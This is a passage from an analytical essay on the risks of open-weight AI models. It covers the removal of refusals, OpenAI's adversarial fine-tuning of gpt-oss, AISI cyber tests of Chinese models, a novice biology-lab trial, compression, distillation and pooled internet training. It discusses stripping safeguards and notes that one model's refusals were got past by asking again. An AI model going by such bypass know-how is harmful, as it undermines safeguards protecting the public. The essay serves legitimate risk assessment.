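The study does establish that testing a model with its refusals in place gives a misleading picture. In such tests, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model looked about as safe as its one-billion-parameter model. In 2025, FAR.AI found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Removing refusals therefore matters more with each generation of models, even if the hobbyists' techniques never improve, because the same edit gives users access to whatever capabilities the developer has added.

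### OpenAI's worst-case test of its own model

OpenAI ran the most thorough test of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues played the role of an attacker who had strong technical skills, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods. For biology, they trained gpt-oss-120b to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with mistakes that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text.

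The biology training raised scores substantially on many tests. On OpenAI's own tests, the model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on all but one test, where it led by one point. On four outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, despite training specifically for that. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known threats.

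Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser. An attacker with far less money could probably get much of the same gain, since removing refusals is cheap. This counts against the argument that removal adds nothing, at least on tests where the original model refused. But on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss without a browser. Anyone willing to switch models, or to prompt around their refusals, had less to gain from an altered gpt-oss.

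In cybersecurity, by contrast, removing refusals added nothing, because the original gpt-oss never refused any of the tests. Training improved its score on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and no version beat o3. In simulated computer networks, every model tested failed every time unless it received hints. Most failures were general errors, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set.

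The results call for some caution because OpenAI was testing a product it wanted to release, though the paper is open about its weaknesses. The team did not give rival open-weight models the same hostile training, so it underestimated how dangerous they could become. If anything, this makes gpt-oss look worse by comparison. The team's training data was also fairly small, and better software around the model might have improved its results. The paper's biggest limitation now is its age, because open-weight models have improved a great deal since August 2025.

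Wallace and colleagues also warn that marginal uplift can mislead. Each new open-weight model could look harmless because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, while the series as a whole reaches a dangerous level. The same problem applies to uncensored models. The hundredth uncensored copy of a model adds almost nothing, but only because ninety-nine others were uploaded before it.

### Large Chinese models and the cyber gap

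The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 on cyberattack skills. They performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. The gap had been six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025.

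The range comes from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, from work for a technically minded beginner to problems that usually need an expert with ten years' experience. On these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. The second was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier.

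AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. It also thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open models, which it made no special effort to optimise. Cheaper attempts also let attackers try more often. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

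Both Chinese models were ordinary releases with their refusals intact, but the refusals barely affected the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally declined a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works), and AISI got past this by asking a few more times. Removing every refusal would have raised the scores very little. A model might refuse more often if the user described a real victim, which AISI's exercises didn't do.

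Moonshot's Kimi K3 had similar results. AISI and its American counterpart tested it jointly in July, shortly before the weights came out, and CAISI (2026) reported that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. On average it reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten tries. The simulated network in The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so that one success shows only that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly protected network by itself once someone had given it a way in. On a test of writing attacks against known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so in 20 of 41 cases on average. Moonshot's own figures suggest that the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro is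 much better at exploiting software flaws.

CAISI tested the American models with some of their companies' safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. The public versions have those safeguards on, so a criminal can't use the best closed model at full strength. If Anthropic and OpenAI would block him, his best alternative to Kimi K3 may have been GLM-5.2, the previous leading open-weight model. In that case, Kimi K3's improvement over GLM-5.2 is a better guide to marginal uplift than its gap with the best closed models. That uplift came from Moonshot's decision to publish the weights. Hobbyists who later removed Kimi K3's refusals made it only slightly more useful for hacking, because it already helped with most hacking tasks.

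These results can't be carried over to biology or chemistry. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from its cyber tests, and several open-weight models did refuse to answer questions about biological threats from OpenAI's researchers. Removing refusals should matter more there, provided the model's answers are good enough to help.

### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked through up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI tools and let the other 77 also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Nobody taught the participants laboratory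 technique or told them which materials to use. Five tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease and carries the gene for a glowing protein.

The trial's main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, which is not a meaningful difference. AI helped more clearly with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

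So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After seeing the results, they combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, doing better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

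The models ran without the companies' safety filters, so the trial comes closer to testing a model without refusals than a trial using ordinary subscriptions would. It compared success with a model's answers to success with a search engine, and found a modest difference for this kind of work. It didn't compare models with and without refusals. The quality of the help often held people back. Models frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and the AI group asked for its first materials sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less.

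Work done on a computer gave very different results. Zhang had novices work on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't using them fully. The two studies are compatible, because an AI model can supply a missing fact or check a calculation but cannot do physical lab work. AI would probably help someone planning harm most with reading and design, and least with tasks that need manual skill.

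The laboratory trial is fairly good evidence, but only about novices who had four hours of AI training, spent eight weeks at the bench and used models from mid-2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts open-weight models four to eight months behind closed ones, so the best of them had probably matched the trial's models by early 2026. A novice with an uncensored copy of one would have been in roughly the same position as the trial's AI group, assuming that removing the refusals did little damage to the model.

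Today's models may add more than the trial found, because it included GPT-5 only for its last two weeks or so and much stronger models have come out since. The same AISI report finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. That is a reason to expect more uplift than in 2025, but high scores have misled people before. Models were already beating experts on several biology benchmarks before the trial began, and the specialists and forecasters whom Hong and colleagues surveyed expected 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, which was too high. The trial's result also isn't an estimate of the worst case, as Hong and colleagues themselves warn. It didn't test people with real training, who can spot a model's mistakes, and newer biology tools make fewer of the sequence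 errors that caused problems for the novices.

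## What hobbyists add besides removing refusals

Hobbyists also compress models, merge them, fine-tune them on new material and connect them to other software. Each of these changes might increase the most that anyone can do with an open-weight model, or it might only let more people get close to that limit. Wider access can still be dangerous, because it includes people who previously had no access to a strong private model.

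### Making models fit on home computers

Quantization saves memory by rounding a model's weights. The software splits the weights into small blocks, often of 32, and stores one scale for each block. At 4 bits, it replaces every weight with a whole number from −8 to 7. If a block's scale is 0.1, a weight of 0.31 is stored as 3 and read back as 0.30. Each bit removed doubles the distance between neighbouring values, so rounding errors grow quickly at low bit counts.

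At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes and a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140. At 4 bits, they take up 4 and 35 gigabytes. Real files are a little larger because they include scaling factors and keep some parts of the model at higher precision. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) compressed Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in thirteen ways with llama.cpp, a free program for running models locally. The 4-bit versions came to between 4.7 and 5.1 gigabytes.

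The 70-billion-parameter model needs at least two 80-gigabyte data-centre cards at 16 bits but fits on one at 4 bits, according to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026). Even at 4 bits, it doesn't fit on Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes. The card also needs room for the text the model is working on. Epoch AI allows about 7 gigabytes for a text of 8,000 tokens and 2 more for overhead, which leaves space for a 4-bit model of about 40 billion parameters. A 20,000-token text takes up about 16 gigabytes, which lowers the limit to roughly 25 billion parameters on the same assumptions.

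On short tests, models lose little at 4 bits. The original Llama 3.1 8B averaged 69.5 on Kurt's five benchmarks, and the 4-bit versions averaged between 68.0 and 69.2. The smallest 3-bit version averaged 65.5. Nearly half of its loss came from school mathematics, where the score dropped from 77.6 to 68.3, while its score on a test of common sense hardly changed. *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024), an older and much larger study, found that 4-bit versions of Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters kept about 99% of their score on one set of tests and 96% to 99% on a harder set.

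Short tests miss some of the damage from compression. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) looked at compressed versions of Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 model on DeepSWE, a set of 113 software engineering tasks that take an agent about 150 actions on average. An existing 3-bit version scored within a point of the original on competition mathematics but solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks in results published by the company Unsloth. One 4-bit version solved 90% as many, and another, from Nvidia, did at least as well as the original.

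Kim then made new versions by adjusting the compressed model against what the original had written while working as an agent, rather than against short pieces of web text, as developers often do. The 3-bit version takes up 10.1 gigabytes and solved 47 of the 113 tasks, compared with 44 for the original, a difference within the noise. The 2.5-bit version solved 46, and the 2-bit version only 33. These are Kim's own results, from one attempt per task on one model, but if they hold up, a model that needed a top gaming card will fit on a fairly ordinary one.

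A compressed model can at best match the original, but compression lets many more people run the model, and volunteers deserve much of the credit. Kurt describes llama.cpp's file formats as community-driven, worked out in public discussions rather than in research papers. Companies and university laboratories have also done a lot of the recent work on very small files.

### How soon frontier performance reaches a gaming card

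Epoch AI estimated the delay by drawing one trend line through the scores of the best models that fit on a top gaming card with their weights stored at 4 bits, and another through the scores of the best models of any kind. The lines were an average of 6.3 months apart on Artificial Analysis's index, a little over 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people choose between answers from unnamed models. The data stop in August 2025, so the estimate is more than a year old.

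The true delay is probably longer. Epoch AI warns that small models are more likely to be tuned for benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models* found that public tests tend to make open models in general look better than they are. The scores also come from benchmark sites and developers, who would normally test a model uncompressed. Compressing a model to 4 bits should matter little for short questions but could matter more for long tasks.

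In his talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that a single RTX 5090 would be able to run a model about as capable as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was already four months behind the closed model it matched on AISI's short cyber tasks, so the forecast implies a delay of nearly two years. Osman advocates running AI at home, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the delay. A hobbyist with one good card can probably run something like the closed models of one to two years earlier.

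Hobbyists did little to shorten this delay. Nearly all the small models in Epoch AI's data come from companies such as Alibaba, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Epoch AI attributes the short delay to the growing scale of open models, better graphics cards, and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers.

### Do merges and community fine-tunes beat their base models?

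Merging two models by averaging their weights might combine their strengths, but it adds no knowledge that neither model had. 10a Labs counted 547 merges among the 12,360 repositories it linked to the removal of safeguards, or about 4%. Some people who made these merges wanted to give an uncensored model better reasoning, but the simple merges in the *AlignMerge* research often did worse on ordinary tasks.

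Good independent tests of community models are scarce, partly because hobbyists publish far more models than anyone has time to test. Epoch AI left some possibly important open models out of its analysis because nobody had published scores for them. Its data still allow a few comparisons between models of similar size.

| Model | Released | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
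| Mistral Small 3 (24 billion parameters) | January 2025 | 46 | 66 | 24 |
| DeepHermes 3, Nous Research's fine-tune of a Mistral model of that size | March 2025 | 38 | 58 | 18 |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | 47 | 70 | 26 |
| A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs | January 2025 | 62 | 74 | 41 |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B | March 2025 | 59 | 76 | 48 |
| LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 74 | 82 | 51 |

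GPQA tests graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro covers a broad range of academic subjects. DeepHermes 3, from a group known for community models, scored lower than Mistral's own assistant on all three measures. The comparison isn't perfect because Epoch AI collected the scores from several sources, and some of Mistral's came from its own announcement. The index is the fairest of the three because Artificial Analysis calculated it for both models. DeepHermes 3 was also a preview, and its makers may have cared more about how it followed instructions or played a character than about science questions. Laufer and colleagues found a similar narrowing on Hugging Face, where models' descendants tend to go from supporting many languages to only English.

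Hobbyists who claim that a merge beats its parents may have been lucky. Suppose someone makes twenty merges that are all as good as the parent, and chance typically moves each score by about two points. The best of the twenty will score nearly four points above the parent on average, and its maker will want to publish that one. Kurt's results include a real case of scores rising for no good reason, in which several 5-bit copies of Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better at mathematics than the original, although rounding a model's weights can't teach it mathematics.

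Tuning for one test can also produce odd results. In Epoch AI's data, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B scored 61 on GPQA, 18 points above Google's Gemma 3 27B, but only 52 on MMLU-Pro, 15 points below Gemma. Either Tencent's model was much better prepared for one kind of question, or the testers used different methods. A single benchmark score on a model's page is weak evidence that the model has improved, whether a company or a hobbyist posted it.

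Even when a fine-tune makes a model more capable, the result is usually much weaker than the best open models, because hobbyists mostly work with small ones. 10a Labs found that 41% of the uncensored entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. In *The ATOM Report*, a broader study of about 1,500 leading open models, Lambert and Brand (2026) found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three quarters of downloads, though the real share is probably lower because automated software inflates the figures for small models. An 8-billion-parameter model could gain ten points from a fine-tune and still be far weaker than an unmodified Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone with enough money can run on rented machines.

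### Training on a stronger model's answers

In distillation, the stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. Volunteers were already distilling ChatGPT in 2023 to build LLaMA assistants.

DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's outputs, which raised its scores from 47 to 62 on GPQA and from 26 to 41 on the Artificial Analysis index. Its MMLU-Pro score rose by only four points. Perhaps the model learned R1's habit of working through a problem at length, which helps more with hard science questions than with recalling facts. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained the same way matched the larger one on MMLU-Pro, at 74, but scored only 48 on GPQA. How much a model learns seems to depend on its own size as well as on the model that teaches it.

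DeepSeek could use the full reasoning of R1, its own open model. A hobbyist who trains a student model to copy a closed model has less to work with. The company that runs the closed model sends only the text of its answers, and if it withholds the reasoning, the student can learn only from the results. The company can also close accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions. The student doesn't learn facts that never come up in the answers, so ten thousand solved algebra problems won't teach it virology.

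A closed model's safeguards also limit what hobbyists can copy from it. If it refuses questions about weapons, they get no useful training material on weapons, but a model trained on its other answers can still pick up general reasoning. Once that reasoning is in an open-weight model, a hobbyist can remove the refusals and apply it to requests that the closed company would have blocked. Distillation can therefore improve the best models available without safeguards, at least until a developer releases something better.

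Newer models usually overtake a distilled model quickly. Within two months of DeepSeek's release, Alibaba's QwQ-32B was seven points ahead of the distilled version of the same size on the Artificial Analysis index. By July, LG's EXAONE 4.0 was ahead on every measure in the table. A hobbyist's distillation competes with free models from companies that have far more computing power, and the hobbyist has to start again with each generation.

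### The software around a model

A model by itself only produces text. Agent software lets it run a program, read the error message and try again. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding models, each with a tool for running Python, on 115 programming competition problems, three times each. The largest, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, solved about 14% and ran code in every successful attempt.

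Mehboob and colleagues didn't test the models without the tool, so this doesn't prove that the 32-billion-parameter model needed it. The model ran code on 71% of the problems and may have solved some of them on the first try. The results for the 7-billion-parameter version are more suggestive. It solved 27 problems across the three rounds, 17 without running any code. After compression to 4 bits, it solved 25, all after running code at least once. The total hardly changed, perhaps because running code let the model correct mistakes that compression had introduced.

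Devstral Small, which Mistral designed to work as an agent, wrote most of its tool calls in the wrong format, so it could rarely use the software available to it. It made a valid call on fewer than 9% of problems and solved about 5%.

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found stronger evidence that agent software hides a model's mistakes. In tests that resemble customer service work, compressed agents scored about as well as the originals overall but often made more mistakes. In the worst case, one model's calls outside the permitted list rose from 649 to 1,646. The final scores barely moved because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per task and the agents usually recovered. When the researchers recalculated the scores with only two failures allowed, the gap between the compressed and original models was thirteen times as wide.

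Recovering from mistakes matters more in long jobs, as a hypothetical example shows. If a job takes 150 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it, a model that makes a mistake in 1% of steps will finish 22% of its jobs. If agent software lets the model catch and correct nine in ten mistakes, it will finish 86%. Compression that doubles the mistake rate would cut the 22% to 5%, but the 86% only to 74%. Recovery is easy in programming, where a failed test wastes only a few seconds. An intruder whose failed attempts set off alarms gets fewer chances, so agent software may add less to a real attack than to a coding benchmark.

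Once a model runs in a decent agent program, switching to another decent one seems to matter less. Kim ran the uncompressed Qwen 3.8 model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Unsloth ran it in mini-swe-agent, a free program. The model solved 44 DeepSWE tasks with Claude Code and an average of 45.7 with mini-swe-agent. On Terminal-Bench it scored 62.6 with Claude Code and 59.2 with mini-swe-agent. The two teams used different numbers of attempts, and results from one model aren't conclusive, but a hobbyist probably won't gain much by building another agent program.

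Agent software increases what a given model can do, and OpenAI attributed much of the improvement in biology in its worst-case test of gpt-oss to a web browser. But the same programs are available for unaltered models, and some of the best come from companies and universities. The hobbyists behind the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found mostly make uncensored models more convenient to use by connecting them to existing tools.

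### Why good training data is scarce

Training on specialised data is the most direct way to add an ability that a base model lacks, but it's also the contribution hobbyists are least equipped to make. Developers have already trained their models on enormous amounts of public text, so another public textbook adds little. The data that could help is mostly private, such as laboratory notes on failed experiments or a security firm's internal code. The people who have it seldom share it with strangers, and they often have legal reasons not to.

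10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models but only 178 malicious datasets. The real imbalance is probably smaller, because some hobbyists may keep their data private and the firm mostly searched for models. Still, hobbyists can use Heretic without any data, but making a useful dataset requires judgement about every example.

Hobbyists can judge the quality of training data for fiction and role-play. They know what good dialogue looks like, they have years of their own stories to train on, and the big developers have little interest in some of what they write. A hobbyist might well produce the best model available for this kind of writing. In biology, an enthusiast without training can't tell a working protocol from a plausible one with a fatal mistake. Training on another model's answers doesn't solve the problem, because the enthusiast can't check those either. Paying experts to check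 them would be expensive, judging by the cost of O'Brien and colleagues' biology dataset.

Programming and hacking are different because a computer can check the results, for example by running a program's tests, so hobbyists can collect correct solutions without being experts. This makes cybersecurity the field where community training is most likely to raise a model's maximum capability. However, OpenAI's researchers gained little from training gpt-oss on hacking puzzles. Moonshot gained far more from further post-training of Kimi K3, but it is a large company with many engineers and a lot of computing power. Good practice tasks are also expensive to build, and hobbyists would need many of them.

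Narrow data can also make a model worse at other subjects. When Kim adjusted an early 2-bit version of the Qwen model using only coding sessions, it scored 77.3% on competition mathematics, compared with 97.7% for the original. Adding general material raised the score to 86.0%. Hobbyists who train a model on one subject may not notice such losses, since they are likely to test only that subject.

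A working specialist with private data is therefore best placed to make a dangerous fine-tune, but probably needs it less than anyone. The danger is that the specialist might publish it, so that others could use it without the same expertise. Volunteers would probably post compressed copies online within days.

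## Could hobbyists train a dangerous model themselves

Hobbyists who strip refusals depend on companies to publish weights, unless they can train a dangerous model themselves. How realistic that is depends on what they try to train. Training a new model as good as the best in the world is far beyond them. A model that matches the best of a few years ago costs less to build, and the cost falls every year. Further training of a downloaded model can take an afternoon on a gaming PC.

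### Years of work for one gaming card

For each token of text, training a model takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The total number of operations is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card from 2022, can in theory do about 8.2 × 10¹³ operations a second, but training never reaches the theoretical speed. Pluralis, a company that organises training runs over the internet, uses 40% as its reference figure for a data centre. At 40%, the card would sustain about 3.3 × 10¹³ operations a second, or roughly 10²¹ in a year (one card-year).

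Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4 and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. The rental prices below assume that an A100, an older data-centre card about four times as fast as the RTX 4090, runs at 40% of its theoretical speed and costs $1.25 an hour. That is the lowest price Cruz gives in *Orion-100B* for a training run by the company Macrocosmos.

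| Task | Operations | Time on one gaming card | Cost of renting A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500,000 years | $1.4 billion |
| Training GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20,000 years | $56 million |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3,300 years | $9 million |
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 4 hours | $1.40 |

A thousand hobbyists running their cards day and night would need 20 years to match GPT-4's training and 500 years to match Grok 4's. Electricity for the 20,000 card-years needed to match GPT-4 would cost about $12 million, at 450 watts per card and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Training GPT-4 took 40 million times as much computation as the fine-tune.

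The table leaves out memory, among other things. During training, a card has to hold the weights, a proposed change for each one and a record of earlier changes, so training needs several times as much memory as running the model. Even the 8-billion-parameter model would not fit on a 24-gigabyte card if a hobbyist trained every weight in the usual way. Hobbyists instead compress the model and train a small set of extra weights alongside it. Willison (2024), in *8th March 2024*, described free software that used this method to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on two gaming cards, with the compressed model split between them. Fine-tuning that model on 10 million tokens would take about 18 hours at the same ideal speed.

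Large runs also break down. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that Meta's training of its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 16,384 cards was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Meta had spare machines and staff to restart the run. The estimates also exclude salaries, the collection of trillions of tokens of text, and the experiments that come before a final run. Macrocosmos ran about 750 such experiments before it attempted a 100-billion-parameter model, and its first public run "fell over almost immediately", as Cruz puts it, because of overload and attacks.

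With these omissions, the table greatly understates the cost of a frontier run, but they matter less for fine-tuning. A hobbyist who ruins ten four-hour runs has lost 40 hours and perhaps $14.

### How machines can train together over the internet

A hobbyist who lacks the computing power to train a model alone could try pooling machines with others. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this kind of community effort from large companies linking their own data centres. The companies have fast dedicated connections, while hobbyists have ordinary home internet.

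The usual way to train a model across many machines is to give each one a copy of the model and different text to learn from. The machines then combine their proposed changes so that all the copies stay identical. In a data centre they do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. Home connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that a single exchange for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size would take about 8 days at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second. The full run needs about 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

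Organisers reduce this traffic by having machines exchange changes less often. With DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each machine trains on its own for up to 500 steps before it shares the combined result, with little loss of quality. The machines' copies of the model diverge in the meantime, and the loss of quality grows with the number of machines. According to Epoch AI, going from one machine to eight has about the same effect as cutting the computing power by a third. Epoch AI extrapolates that a run on 10,000 machines might need six times as much computation as one in a data centre.

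They can also send less each time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that combined both ideas, organised by the company Covenant AI in early 2026. Each machine trained for 30 steps, split its changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers, and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The machine added what it had left out to the next round, so small changes arrived late instead of disappearing. Together, the two savings cut traffic by a factor of more than 4,000 compared with sending everything after every step.

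Both approaches require each participant to hold the entire model. Pluralis and Macrocosmos instead split the model, so that each machine holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. The machines then have to communicate constantly, but a participant may need only one gaming card. Macrocosmos compressed each transfer from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2.

### The largest runs so far

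Several companies have used these techniques to train language models from scratch. The card-years in this table come from the same formula as before and do not include the inefficiency of training over the internet.

| Run | Organiser | When | Parameters | Tokens | Card-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 60 |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 290 |
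| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | Early 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 480 |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 26 |
| Orion-100B | Macrocosmos | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 0.7 |
| Pluralis-13B | Pluralis | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | 5 |

Even Covenant-72B, the largest by this measure, used about one fortieth as much computation as GPT-4. Lidin and colleagues found that it scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's similarly sized Llama 2, but did worse on several tests of common sense. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, so the best result of pooled training roughly matched a free model more than two and a half years old. Consilience scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing between four options, but its training run was unfinished.

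Organisers sometimes compete over parameter counts, which don't by themselves show how much a model has learned. Macrocosmos calls Orion-100B the largest run of its kind, but stopped it after about two days because of the cost. At the roughly 9,000 tokens a second it reached, training on as much text as Covenant-72B did would have taken nearly four years. 0G Labs (2026) claimed in a press release that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, eight months before Covenant's announcement. It also said it was retraining the model in public and would publish the weights.

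### Who paid for the machines

Volunteers supplied little of this computing power. Each participant in the Covenant run needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre cards, and Cruz says renting eight cost about $50 an hour, or $36,000 a month. Anyone was allowed to take part, but Cruz writes that "almost no one can join". Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people to contribute to AI projects. An automatic validator tested whether each participant's changes improved the model and gave low scores to those who seemed to copy others. Participation still fell below expectations partway through, and Covenant had to lengthen the run.

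Prime Intellect's first contributors had to rent cards that the company had chosen, at around $20 an hour, according to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*. Investors paid for much of the rest, and Weiss (2025) reported one such investment in *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*. Organisers typically don't publish the total cost of their runs, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), so it is hard to tell whether pooling saves money.

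Pluralis-8B came closest to a community effort. Over 40 days, 330 outside machines, most with consumer cards, joined the run a total of 669 times and left 607 times. Avraham and colleagues report that the run was 63% as efficient as one in a data centre. However, a snapshot of Pluralis' dashboard from early in the run showed the company supplying 92% of the computing power. Even if outsiders had supplied half the computing power over the whole run, they would have contributed only 13 card-years.

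Projects with less money behind them are far smaller. CrowdGPT, a crowd-training project, has roughly half a billion parameters, judging by its starting weights, which take up about 1 gigabyte at 16 bits. *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes a run that moves from one graphics card to the next, because each training step depends on the one before. This lets people take turns paying but doesn't make training any faster. Training Covenant-72B on one gaming card at a time would take 480 years.

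Pooled runs would also be awkward for anyone who wanted to build a dangerous model. Covenant's participants downloaded the training text to their own machines, so a group training on secret weapons research this way would have to give it to strangers. Pluralis runs a central server that decides who can join, checks that participants use unmodified software and can remove them later. By design, no participant holds the complete model, so the network is useless to a hobbyist who wants a private copy.

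### BLOOM and the French supercomputer

An earlier volunteer project relied on a government supercomputer. Hugging Face coordinated a year-long workshop in which several hundred volunteer researchers and engineers from universities and companies built BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. They trained it between March and July 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, using text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. The French government helped pay for the project.

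Training BLOOM on about 366 billion tokens of text took roughly 390 card-years, not much less than Covenant-72B took almost four years later. Volunteers can therefore organise a large run if someone lends them a supercomputer. But many of BLOOM's contributors were professionals in the field, so it was not a hobby project run by a few enthusiasts at home.

A government that lends a supercomputer can ask how it will be used. No public computing centre would knowingly host a project to help people make weapons, and it is hard to disguise a training run that occupies a national machine for months. BLOOM's developers also released the model under a licence that prohibits harmful uses.

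### How far pooled training could grow

Epoch AI expects that existing techniques could be combined to train much larger models over the internet, and thinks even a frontier-sized run is probably technically feasible. But it doubts that organisers can gather enough machines. The largest network it found in December 2025 was about 300 times smaller than the largest AI data centres.

The biggest pooled runs had been growing about twentyfold a year since 2020, and frontier runs about fivefold. If both trends continued, pooled training would catch up in five and a half years. To judge whether they could continue, Epoch AI looked at two other networks. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers for protein research, could at its peak have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train GPT-4. Bitcoin miners own about $30 billion of equipment, and the same amount of money would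 buy enough AI hardware for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI concludes that today's pooled training networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

Both comparisons probably overstate what hobbyists could do. Folding@home's volunteers lent their computers to medical research, and each computer could work separately on a small piece of the problem. Bitcoin miners get paid. A project to train an openly dangerous model would struggle to attract either donors or investors.

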